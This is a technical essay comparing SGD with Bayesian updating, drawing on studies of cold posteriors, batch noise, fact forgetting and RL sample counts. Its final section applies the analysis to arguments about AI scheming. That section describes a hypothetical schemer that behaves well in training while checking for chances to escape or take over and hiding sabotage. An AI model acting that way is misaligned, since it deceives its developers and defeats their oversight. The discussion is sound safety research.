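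A single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain is very unlikely to jump between valleys isolated by barriers, yet on most test images its samples made nearly as wide a range of predictions as samples from several chains combined. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions in which networks behave quite differently. SGD may not be able to follow the same connections, because it has almost no noise in flat directions, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo pushes the parameters in every direction.

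Even this reference may give inaccurate volumes. By a standard test of convergence, the chains agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler can miss regions that hold most of the posterior. Such an error could badly distort the odds between two particular solutions while leaving average predictions almost unchanged.

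### Posteriors colder than Bayes

Other experiments test how much weight the data should have for a network to predict well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from posteriors at different temperatures, measured as multiples of the exact posterior's temperature (nT in the earlier notation). The posterior is exact at nT = 1. At nT = 0.1, each example counts as if it appeared ten times in the dataset, and the prior is sharper by the same factor.

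Wenzel and colleagues used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on 20,000 film reviews. At nT = 1, averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. The image classifier improved greatly once nT was below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 it was better than both the exact posterior and SGD. For the text classifier, the best values were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They call this improvement at low nT the cold-posterior effect. They also found that many earlier successes of Bayesian methods in deep learning had used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

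They tested several possible causes:

- **The sampler.** It passed their checks of accuracy. On small networks with data generated from the prior itself, where the exact posterior has to be best, it performed best at nT = 1 and agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
- **Gradient noise.** Values below one remained best at every batch size they tried, from 32 to 256 for the image classifier.
- **Loss of a helpful starting point.** They trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler for 500 epochs and switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so the sampler had not destroyed anything that SGD needed.
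- **The prior.** A random draw from their prior typically assigned most images to the same few classes, which is a poor assumption about photographs. But no choice of variance removed the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues identified the main cause as data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they turned it off in Wenzel's code, the effect disappeared. In their experiments on film reviews, which used no augmentation, nT = 1 gave the best accuracy and predicted probabilities. They suggest that augmentation effectively increases the amount of data, so it may be reasonable for each original image to count more than once.

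Laurence Aitchison proposed a related explanation based on data curation. Dataset curators often keep only images on which several labellers agree. If four people independently gave the same label, the likelihood should include that label's probability four times, so counting it once underestimates the evidence. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title alone, so there is probably no single cause.

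These experiments are only indirect evidence about SGD. The temperature at which a posterior predicts best may differ from the temperature at which SGD operates, and SGD may predict well for reasons unrelated to any posterior. The experiments do show that the Bayesian benchmark is less definite than k = n suggests. If one photograph provides several augmented examples, or one label represents the judgement of four people, it is unclear what n should be. The choice might change n by a factor of five or ten, which is small compared with the factors of thousands or millions by which some of the earlier estimates of k differ from n.

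### Training without SGD

If volume alone explained which functions networks learn, gradients would be unnecessary. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights and keeping the networks that happened to fit the training data with low loss. These networks also did well on test data, which *Neural Redshift* attributes to the architecture. The result held with a different loss function, but not with an architecture that has no preference for simple functions.

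Guessing works only for very small datasets. One can estimate how small from a theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues used to bound the test error of a posterior sample. If P is the probability that a random network fits all n training labels, the average error ε satisfies approximately

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln(1/P) / n.

For a convolutional network and 10,000 digit images in two classes, the bound on the error was 13.4%. This implies that P is about e^(−1,400), so guessing would take around 10^600 attempts. SGD's actual error was 2.3%. Both figures rose on harder image sets, to a bound of 17.5% and an error of 7.1% for clothing, and to 48.5% and 32.0% for CIFAR-10. This pattern is expected if SGD samples roughly by volume, but the upper bound is too loose to exclude large departures from that behavior.

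Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) compared randomly sampled and SGD-trained networks that fitted small training sets, varying width and depth separately. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when sampled at random, so the improvement came from SGD and not from the volume of parameter space that fits the data. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods.

Another approach keeps the gradients but removes their noise by computing every step from the whole dataset. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this changed test performance by at most a few percentage points. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2021) later used full-batch training to match SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10, after adding explicit regularisation to replace the effect of the noise.

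The similar accuracy of full-batch training and ordinary SGD is a problem for any account in which noise determines which solution SGD finds by bringing it to equilibrium. According to the temperature formula, full-batch training has a temperature of zero and an unlimited k, so in equilibrium even the smallest loss difference would outweigh any volume ratio. If ordinary SGD were also in equilibrium, removing the noise should greatly change which solutions it finds. The similar accuracy suggests that the starting point and the path downhill determine most of the outcome in both cases. But test accuracy is a coarse measure, and two methods with equal accuracy can still tend toward different solutions among those with nearly equal loss.

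### An experiment that would measure k

None of these experiments measured k. The counting studies hold the loss difference δ at zero, the posterior studies compare average predictions, and the studies without SGD mostly measure test accuracy. The polygon experiment by Chen, Lau and colleagues came closer because it had two solutions of known volume and loss, but δ was fixed and no run moved between the two solutions. To measure k, researchers would need to vary a small δ while holding the volume ratio R constant.

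They could start with a network that has two distinct solutions, A and B, and measure R by drawing random networks or by using a method like that of Pakman and colleagues. R should be modest, perhaps 100, so that both solutions appear among 10,000 training runs. A and B should make identical predictions except on one rare kind of example. If that kind makes up a fraction f of the data and A predicts it better by c nats, then

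δ = f·c.

With c = 0.1, raising f from 10^-5 to 10^-2 would raise δ from 10^-6 to 10^-3 without changing the network. The two solutions would have to be different ways of computing the answer, with no useful intermediate solution. Otherwise SGD could settle on a blend of the two, and the experiment would measure how SGD estimates a single parameter.

The first set of runs should have δ = 0. How often SGD finds a solution can differ from what its volume predicts by a factor of ten, even among equally good solutions, so the odds measured in these runs are a better baseline than R. The researchers would then increase δ and plot the log-odds of A against it. If SGD weights loss differences exponentially, the plot will be a straight line with slope k.

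The table gives the share of runs that would end at A after a million fresh examples, assuming the baseline odds are 1 to 100. The third column uses the equilibrium value of k for η = 0.01, B = 50 and σ² = 1.

| Loss difference δ | Bayes' rule (k = 1,000,000) | SGD in equilibrium (k = 10,000) | Volume only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^-6 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^-5 | 99.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
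| 10^-4 | 100% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 10^-3 | 100% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

The number of runs that end at A would vary by chance by about 10 in either direction around a baseline of 99. A loss difference of 10^-5 would therefore be enough to distinguish Bayes' rule from the other two possibilities, but distinguishing equilibrium from volume would require a difference of about 10^-4.

Repeating the experiment with ten million examples would test whether k grows with the data. Under Bayes' rule, k would become ten times larger, while in equilibrium it would stay the same. Starting half the runs near A and half near B could test for equilibrium. If the final shares still depended on the starting point, barriers or slow movement would be controlling the result, and the measured k would apply only to that length of training.

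## Evidence from the training of large language models

Measuring k directly would take thousands of training runs, far too many for a large language model. The available evidence comes from fewer runs with altered batch sizes, learning rates or data.

### Batch noise in single-pass training

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether batch noise affects which solution a network finds when it sees each example only once, as a large language model usually does. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. They also trained one image classifier on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and another on ImageNet. The ImageNet runs made ten passes over randomly altered images, so they only imitate single-pass training. For comparison, they also trained each model with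 repeated passes over a small sample of its data (about 100 million tokens for the language model).

With repeated data, large batches learned faster at first, but small batches ended at a lower loss. That late advantage disappeared with fresh data, where larger batches had lower loss after any given number of steps. Small batches were still more efficient per example on CIFAR-5m.

This leaves open whether the noisier runs were approaching the same solution. To find out, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then raised the batch size to 512. The loss fell sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. When they instead lowered the batch size from 512 to 64 partway through, the loss jumped and then followed a shifted copy of the batch-size-64 curve.

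Vyas and colleagues also compared the models' predictions, measuring the distance between two probability distributions as half the sum of their absolute differences. At equal loss, the model that had switched to 512 differed from a model trained at 512 throughout by about as much as two models trained at 512 throughout differed from each other when they started from different random weights. They conclude that SGD takes noisy steps along a "golden path" that noiseless gradient descent would also follow. For a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise, they prove that the average position of many SGD runs equals the position of noiseless descent.

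This is good evidence that batch noise in single-pass training has little lasting effect on what a model learns about typical data. Early noise did not commit the models to a valley with noticeably higher loss. The tests are much less informative about small differences in loss. Suppose half of all low-noise runs end at solution A and half at solution B. Two low-noise runs then end at different solutions half the time. A low-noise run and a noisier run also end at different solutions half the time, whatever share of the noisier runs end at A, so the average distance would be the same even if every noisier run ended at B. The text comparison also used only three pairs of runs, and its average over 32,000 sequences would hide a difference that appears on one input in a million.

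### Noise scale and critical batch size

Another way to judge how noisy training is, relative to its signal, is to see how large a batch can get before extra examples stop helping. Let G be the average gradient, C the per-example covariance and H the matrix of curvatures. If the loss is close to quadratic, one step of SGD lowers it on average by

η|G|² − ½η² · [GᵀHG + Tr(HC)/B].

With the best learning rate for each batch size, this reduction equals the largest possible one divided by 1 + B_noise/B, where

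B_noise = Tr(HC) / (GᵀHG).

When the batch size equals B_noise, a step makes half as much progress as a noiseless step would. With a batch a tenth of that size, a step makes 9% as much progress, but each example contributes 91% of the most it could. Smaller batches therefore need fewer examples but more steps to make the same progress, and this tradeoff is inefficient when the batch size is far above or below B_noise.

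McCandlish and colleagues proposed this quantity, B_noise, as an estimate of the critical batch size, the largest batch that still uses data efficiently. If the curvature is equal in every direction, H cancels and B_noise reduces to their simpler noise scale, Tr(C)/|G|². OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) argued that increasingly large batches were likely to become useful because complex tasks tend to have noisier gradients.

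Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly in OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained branches from saved copies of each model with different batch sizes for two billion tokens, and took the critical size to be the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of what smaller batches reached. In both models, the critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. When they retrained OLMo 1B with a batch size that grew in the same way, it reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

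The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude below these measurements, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point out that the formula assumes plain SGD as well as equal curvature, and language models usually train with Adam. Steep directions may also distort the estimate. The parameters bounce around in them, which makes the average gradient at any moment large, while lasting progress comes from flat directions, where the gradient is far weaker. If this explains the gap, the simple noise scale greatly understates how noisy training is for the weak signals that matter here.

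The critical batch size also depends on how much data the whole run uses. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch contains about 22.91 · n^0.47 tokens for a run of n tokens. The formula gives 390,000 tokens for a run of one billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

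A larger batch by itself lowers the temperature T, but engineers normally raise the learning rate η at the same time. Merrill and colleagues raise it in proportion to √B, the usual rule for Adam. Adam's temperature is ησ/(2√B), so T and the equilibrium value of k stay the same. The usual rule for plain SGD, which raises η in proportion to B, also leaves T unchanged. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that the square-root rule needed only a small correction in their tuning runs. Larger batches therefore save time, but under these rules they do little to bring SGD closer to Bayes' rule by making it more sensitive to small loss differences.

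### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

Lowering the learning rate on its own does reduce the temperature, and developers usually do this towards the end of a large run. The loss then drops within a short time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, explain the drop with a version of the river-valley picture that has one steep direction x and one gentle direction y:

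L(x, y) = c(y) + ½ · a(y) · x².

Here c(y) is the height of the river, and the second term is the loss added by bouncing between the banks. For plain SGD, the bouncing adds an average of ηs²/4, where s is the standard deviation of the batch gradient. For a simplified form of Adam that moves each parameter by η according to the sign of its gradient, it adds about 0.31ηs. In both cases the added loss is proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on how steep the banks are.

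Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-small. They trained it for 10,000 steps, mostly at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, and lowered the rate to various final values over the last 1,000. Except at the lowest rates, the final loss was close to

3.145 + 110 · (final learning rate).

The bouncing therefore accounted for about 0.066 nats at the main learning rate. They infer from the measured noise that the bouncing took place in about five million directions, or 4% of the total. The best final rate was about 5 × 10⁻⁵ rather than zero, because at lower rates the parameters moved too slowly to settle in the time available.

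These measurements also give a rough estimate of k for a real language model. In equilibrium, each steep direction adds T/2 to the loss, so with the measured noise of 7 × 10⁻⁵, T is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats at the main learning rate and 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ at the best final learning rate. The corresponding effective sample sizes are 38 million and 460 million tokens. The run used 4.9 billion tokens, so if tokens count as independent examples, SGD in equilibrium would give loss differences only about a tenth of the weight that Bayes' rule would, even at the end of training. At that weight, an advantage of 10⁻⁶ nats would still overturn a prior ratio of a million.

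However, the estimate doesn't account for whether SGD can move between two solutions, and 1,000 steps at a falling learning rate leave little time for that. The shape of the valley could also matter more. If one solution were 1% more sharply curved than another in each of the five million directions, it would need a loss about 0.0007 nats lower to compensate at the main learning rate.

Liu and colleagues also derive the schedule that removes the added loss fastest. It first halves the learning rate and then reduces it roughly as 1/t, the same decline that lets SGD match Bayes' rule when estimating an average.

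Noise makes the parameters drift towards flatter regions, which could also stop them from following a river that narrows. Liu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing runs with main learning rates of 3, 6 and 12 × 10⁻⁴ and the same final rate. Runs had nearly the same loss when their learning rates, summed over all steps, were equal, although lower rates did slightly better. This agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that noise has little effect on the route, but the comparison covers only an early stage of training.

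### Learning and forgetting a fact

Facts that seldom appear in the training data come closest to a direct test of accumulation. Each one changes the average loss very little, and researchers can control exactly how often the model sees it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) generated 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the continued pretraining of OLMo 1B and 7B, which used batches of about four million tokens. A third of the passages appeared ten times, once every 100 steps. Another third appeared as often but were reworded each time, and the rest appeared only once. They tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to the final words of test sentences. Some of these sentences were copied from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required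 combining several statements.

The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then partly fell back before the next. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The gains were larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but did not grow with the amount of prior pretraining.

Roughly equal gains fit Bayes' rule, which adds the same amount to the log-odds for each equally informative example. The forgetting fits less well. In the 7B model, the remaining share of the gain fell linearly with the logarithm of the time since the last exposure, losing 14% to 26% of the peak gain for each tenfold increase in that time. For passages repeated word for word to a model partway through pretraining, the fitted line reaches zero after about 10¹¹ tokens, or 25,000 steps.

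One would expect a logarithmic decline if a fact's effect is spread over many directions whose memory windows range from very short to very long. If those directions had similar curvature, the effect would fade exponentially, with a single memory window.

An exact posterior could also lose a fact if the network ran out of capacity and the space was better used for other data. But the rate of forgetting depended on settings that do not appear in Bayes' rule. With a batch one-sixteenth the usual size, the estimated time to complete forgetting fell from about 100 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Measured in steps, it fell much less, from about 25,000 to 11,000. The theory of curvature and memory roughly predicts this, since the length of the window is set in steps and each step uses fewer examples when the batch is smaller. Models late in pretraining forgot repeated passages more slowly, but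 this difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues gave every model the same learning rate.

The table shows how much fading could matter if each exposure adds one unit to the log-probability and each unit fades separately along the fitted line, vanishing after 25,000 steps. It gives the total at the end of a run of 250,000 steps (about a trillion tokens), just before another exposure would be due.

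| Steps between exposures | Total without fading | Total with fading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 8 | 0 |

The total keeps growing throughout training if nothing fades, but with fading it stops growing after 25,000 steps, much as k does in equilibrium. On similar grounds, Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold" beyond which a model never learns a fact because it forgets the fact before seeing it again. However, they tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposures. If a small part of each gain is permanent, the gains on even very rare facts would eventually add up.

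### A threshold share of the data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with web text and tested whether they could recall details such as a person's birthplace. They found a threshold in the share of biographies that more training did not overcome. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Its recall climbed steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% but about 80% of the details at 40%.

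Gu and colleagues then trained the smaller model sixteen times as long, with biographies making up 20% of the data. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The larger model did no better after about 200 exposures. As the biographies' share of the data fell, the number of steps the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion to the inverse of that share. Below 40%, it began to grow exponentially or even faster.

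This looks like a clear failure to accumulate evidence. Forgetting between exposures probably didn't cause it, because the smaller model was trained on each biography about once every 170 million tokens. That interval is far shorter than those at which Chang and colleagues expect complete forgetting, although their models were much larger.

Gu and colleagues' own explanation is that the model has limited capacity and does best to spend it where it lowers the loss most. Suppose a model can store M bits, and its loss on web text falls towards a minimum in proportion to M^(−α). One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss in proportion to M^(−α−1). A bit spent on a fact lowers it in proportion to the fact's frequency in the whole dataset. The fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency is above a threshold proportional to

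1/M^(α+1).

In their experiments, the threshold fell with model size roughly as 1/M^1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1/M^1.28. They could also raise facts above the threshold by discarding some of the biographies, which made the remaining ones more frequent. In a model with 410 million parameters, recall rose from near zero to 37% when they kept half of the biographies and to 40% when they kept 56%, but it was near zero again when they kept 62.5%.

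If limited capacity causes the threshold, the threshold is not evidence against Bayesian accumulation. The network with the lowest loss then uses its capacity for web text and ignores the biographies, so the loss difference δ favours ignoring them. Given enough data, an exact posterior over the same network's parameters would also come to ignore them. But the theory describes only models that have finished training, so it doesn't explain why learning becomes so slow near the threshold. That may depend on how SGD moves through parameter space.

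Experiments published in 2025 also found that roughly the same number of documents can teach a language model a pattern regardless of the dataset's size. This fits Bayes' rule, because evidence depends on the number of examples and not on their share of the dataset.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) discusses the hypothesis that at each step SGD favours the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior at some sample size n, which increases during training. SGD could then favour a simple solution with a higher loss early in training and one with a lower loss later. The equal gains from repeated exposures and the constant number of documents both fit the hypothesis. The forgetting contradicts it, because a posterior at a larger n still contains all the earlier evidence, and its odds don't depend on the batch size or on how far apart the examples were. The capacity threshold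 is compatible with the hypothesis but provides little support for it, since any method that minimises the loss would probably show it.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Weak signals have less chance to accumulate in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In pretraining, every token provides a target, and the gradient raises the probability of that token and lowers the probability of the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole answer and often receives only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit (0.69 nats) of information, however long the answer is. Reinforcement learning also usually involves far fewer updates. OLMo's pretraining runs past 360,000 steps, whereas a reinforcement learning run may last a few thousand or fewer.

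The comparison of drift with diffusion gives an idea of how many episodes a small advantage needs. Suppose a model shows behaviour A in a fraction p of episodes and behaviour B in the rest, and A earns c more reward on average. Let s now be the standard deviation of the reward from all other causes. The gradient on the log-odds of A averages p(1 − p)c per episode and has a standard deviation of about s√(p(1 − p)). Drift therefore overtakes noise after about

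s² / (p(1 − p)c²)

episodes. The table uses s = 0.5 and c = 0.01.

| Share of episodes that show A | Episodes needed | Expected appearances of A in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.5 million | 1,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.5 billion | 1 |

In the last row, a run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of never producing A. If a behaviour never appears in the samples, its reward can't affect the gradient, however large that reward would be. Its probability may still change, because it shares parameters with behaviours that do appear. The KL-penalised optimum, which weights every possible output by its reward, is therefore a poor guide to how training will affect very rare behaviours. In pretraining, by contrast, the data come from outside the model, so a pattern can contribute to the gradient even if the model would never have produced it.

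Counts of changed weights, such as Gao and Gao's, depend heavily on the number format, so they don't by themselves show that reinforcement learning leaves most of the network unchanged. In the earlier comparison of 16-bit formats, about eight times as many weights had changed in FP16 as in the coarser bf16 after the first round of training.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about 10⁻⁶ per step. Over 1,000 steps, movements in random directions add up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.16% of a weight of 0.02, while movements in a constant direction add up to about 10⁻³, or 5%. A weight of that size has to move about 6 × 10⁻⁵ before its bf16 value changes. Random movements would seldom take it that far in 1,000 steps, but constant movement in one direction would do so in about 60. A weight whose bf16 value stays the same has therefore probably not been pushed strongly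 and consistently in one direction, but it may well have moved.

Such small steps also make forgetting less of a problem. With a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW's averaging window at this learning rate is ten million steps, thousands of times longer than the run. Steep curvature can still erase early updates sooner, but for rare behaviours, how often the model samples them limits learning more than forgetting does. Pretraining largely determines both this frequency and the prior ratio R that a small difference in reward has to overcome.

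## What the comparison implies for arguments about scheming

The argument about scheming weighs a small loss difference δ against a large prior ratio R. The loss difference comes from a schemer's extra reasoning, and the prior ratio comes from the variety of goals that would lead a model to scheme. Below, A is a model that does not scheme and B is a schemer.

Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with ordinary methods. His arguments compare SGD to Bayes' rule in more than one way.

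### Performance and inductive bias

Carlsmith describes two ways a property such as simplicity could affect which model SGD produces. In the "contributors to reward" frame, simplicity changes δ. It matters only because it helps performance, since a simpler goal takes up fewer parameters and leaves more for the task. In the "extra criteria" frame, simplicity changes R, and SGD is more likely to produce a simpler model even when that model performs no better.

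Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Carlsmith that the two frames are equivalent if the constants are right. This is true of exact Bayesian updating, where the constant is the number of examples. For SGD, the constant is k, the weight that training gives to loss differences. Nobody has measured k for a choice of this kind, so it still matters whether an advantage belongs to δ or R.

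Carlsmith bases part of his case for an extra criterion on work by Mingard and colleagues. If SGD approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior, and random initialisation favours simple functions, then training is biased towards simplicity before reward has any effect. He says he hasn't investigated this in depth. The inference requires only that SGD selects functions by volume, so it doesn't depend on k.

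Carlsmith's reply to a naive version of the counting argument depends much more on k. His toy case has 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and he supposes that each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then offset the ratio, and a large training run may have a million. But a step that halves both the schemers and the non-schemers leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio shifts only if one group predicts the data better than the other. With a δ of 10^-9 nats per token and a million tokens per batch, exact updating shifts the log-odds by 0.001 nats per step, compared with 0.69 nats for halving the ratio. Offsetting 2^100 would then take about 69,000 steps, which fits into a million-step run, but only if training accumulates evidence as Bayes' rule does.

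### Estimates of the costs and benefits

Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Any advanced model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its training, so the saving can come only from how the model marks one of its concepts as the goal. If it has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. This assumes that the intended goal has a label of roughly average length.

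Fifty parameters are a negligible share of the model's capacity, but their effect on the prior ratio may not be negligible. Under a prior that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit, a saving of 50 bits makes a goal 2^50 times as probable. Exact updating with a δ of 10^-9 would need 3.5 × 10^10 examples to overturn that ratio. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore good evidence that simpler goals contribute little to reward, but it doesn't show that they have little effect on R.

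Such a prior also limits how much the number of schemer-like goals can raise the odds of scheming. The weights of all goals sum to one, so if the intended goal has a weight of 2^-50, all the schemer-like goals together can weigh at most 2^50 times as much, even if there are infinitely many. Multiplying the odds of scheming by 2^50 for simplicity and then again for the number of goals would count the same advantage twice. No experiment has established that a real network's initialisation weights goals this way.

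A schemer, however, has to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide that. According to Carlsmith, the people most worried about schemers tend to expect the amount of extra reasoning to be small in absolute terms. He finds this more plausible for the decision to behave well than for the checking, which he compares to planning a crime in a surveillance state whose police constantly set traps.

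Carlsmith guesses that the drawback of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal. He imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input and uses at least ten of them to decide to behave well, which takes about 0.1% of its computation. For the benefit, he generously assumes that a schemer saves all the parameters for a concept like honesty, which he estimates at 0.0001% of a trillion parameters. He calls the calculation hazy, since a model might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. If it stored the conclusion, training might keep the conclusion and remove the goal behind it, and the model would no longer be a schemer.

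To compare these percentages with δ, suppose that removing 1% of a model's computation or parameters raises a loss of 2 nats by 0.05%. Then removing 0.1% of the computation raises the loss by 10^-4 nats per example, removing 0.0001% of the parameters raises it by 10^-7, and removing 50 parameters in a trillion raises it by 5 × 10^-12. Under Bayes' rule, a δ of 10^-4 would overturn an R of a million after 138,000 examples. It would also easily overturn that R in equilibrium at the temperatures inferred for GPT-2-small.

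Carlsmith warns that both the drawbacks and the benefits could be "in the noise" compared with factors such as how early training stops. Variation that affects A and B equally cancels out of the comparison, as the noise floor does, which weakens this objection. A more serious problem for the argument that extra reasoning counts against schemers is that scheming may seldom require it. If the extra reasoning raised the loss by 10^-4 nats on one input in 100,000 and not at all on the rest, δ would be only 10^-9.

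### Counts of goals and volumes of parameters

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the counting argument would also lead to the false conclusion that neural networks don't generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of them fail on new problems, so the counting argument implies that the network will only memorise its examples. In practice, such networks do generalise.

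Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, which were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes, and nothing about SGD justifies counting each goal as one outcome.

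The addition example rules out a uniform prior over functions for both SGD and exact Bayesian updating. Under that prior, the answers to 992 problems carry no information about any other problem, so even exact updating would never generalise. But the example doesn't rule out a prior based on volume in parameter space. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that functions that generalise occupy far more of that space than most of those that don't, which would explain why simply counting functions fails here.

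Hubinger makes a similar point in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A program that draws a line through a row of points can also contain any amount of unused code, so very many programs draw the same line, even though there may seem to be only one way to draw it and many ways to memorise the points. If each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a pattern that needs only a few fixed bits has far more total weight than one that needs many. Hubinger concludes that a correct count predicts generalisation, and that the addition example refutes only an incorrect count. One of the essay's authors replied that there is no reason to expect this reasoning about abstract computers to apply to neural networks. Hubinger is right that the count has to include every implementation, but the reply is also fair, because R for a neural network has to come from the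 network's own parameters.

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith defends what he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He compares this to guessing where a man named Bob ate dinner in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Good evidence about his tastes would quickly outweigh the number of restaurants of each kind, and Carlsmith accepts that evidence about SGD's biases would likewise outweigh the number of ways to become a schemer.

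He doubts that successful generalisation is such evidence. A schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so scheming isn't obviously a case of overfitting. The usual explanation for generalisation is a bias towards simplicity, and that bias might favour schemers. This is a reasonable reply, but the hazy argument doesn't give a value for R, so we can't calculate what loss difference would overturn it.

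Belrose and Pope also give reasons to think R may be below one, which would mean schemers have less volume. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. These arguments bear on volume more directly than a list of possible goals does, but they are too general to support such a low number.

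In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett agrees that the counting argument is weak but considers 0.1% far too confident. He worries more that developers might accidentally reward scheming. That would reverse the sign of δ, and a training method that accumulated small differences efficiently would then produce schemers more reliably.

### Hypotheses that predict the same data

Some AI safety writers hope to make R more favourable by adding many examples of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. In online debate about this idea in 2026, one supporter argued that SGD provably approximates Bayesian learning, so a pretrained model's mix of characters should approach the mix in its training text. "Provably" is too strong, because the exact results cover only simple models, and the other results mostly assume a single minimum or an equilibrium that real training may not reach.

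A critic objected that no choice of training data could change the relative probability of an aligned model and a sufficiently patient schemer. A schemer might behave well until it encounters a convincing argument against its developers' safety plan. The developers will never train on that situation, because if they had such an argument they would abandon the plan. The two models therefore predict all the training data equally well, so if one was three times as probable as the other before training, it still is afterwards.

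For exact Bayesian updating, this follows from setting δ to zero. It needn't hold for SGD, which can change the odds between equally good solutions, for example when label noise pushes it towards flatter ones. So the objection shows that Bayes' rule offers no protection against a perfect imitator, but not what SGD would do.

The two sides also meant different things by a prior. The critic's prior is a distribution over whole networks before training, while the supporter's is a distribution over the characters that one pretrained model can imitate. Text can change the second distribution if it distinguishes between the characters. Suppose a fictional AI keeps passing up good opportunities to seize power, and a schemer would have had a 1% chance of taking each one. Passing up about 1,400 of them would reduce the odds that the AI is a schemer by a factor of a million. But if the schemer would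 act only in a situation that never appears in the text, passing up these opportunities would not reduce the odds.

An older online dispute concerns whether practical training is Bayesian in any useful sense. One participant argued that exact updating takes so much computation that developers will always prefer something more efficient, such as SGD. Another replied that any effective learning method must approximate Bayes' rule in a weaker sense, in that it needs only a reasonable number of examples to learn anything a rich prior makes fairly probable.

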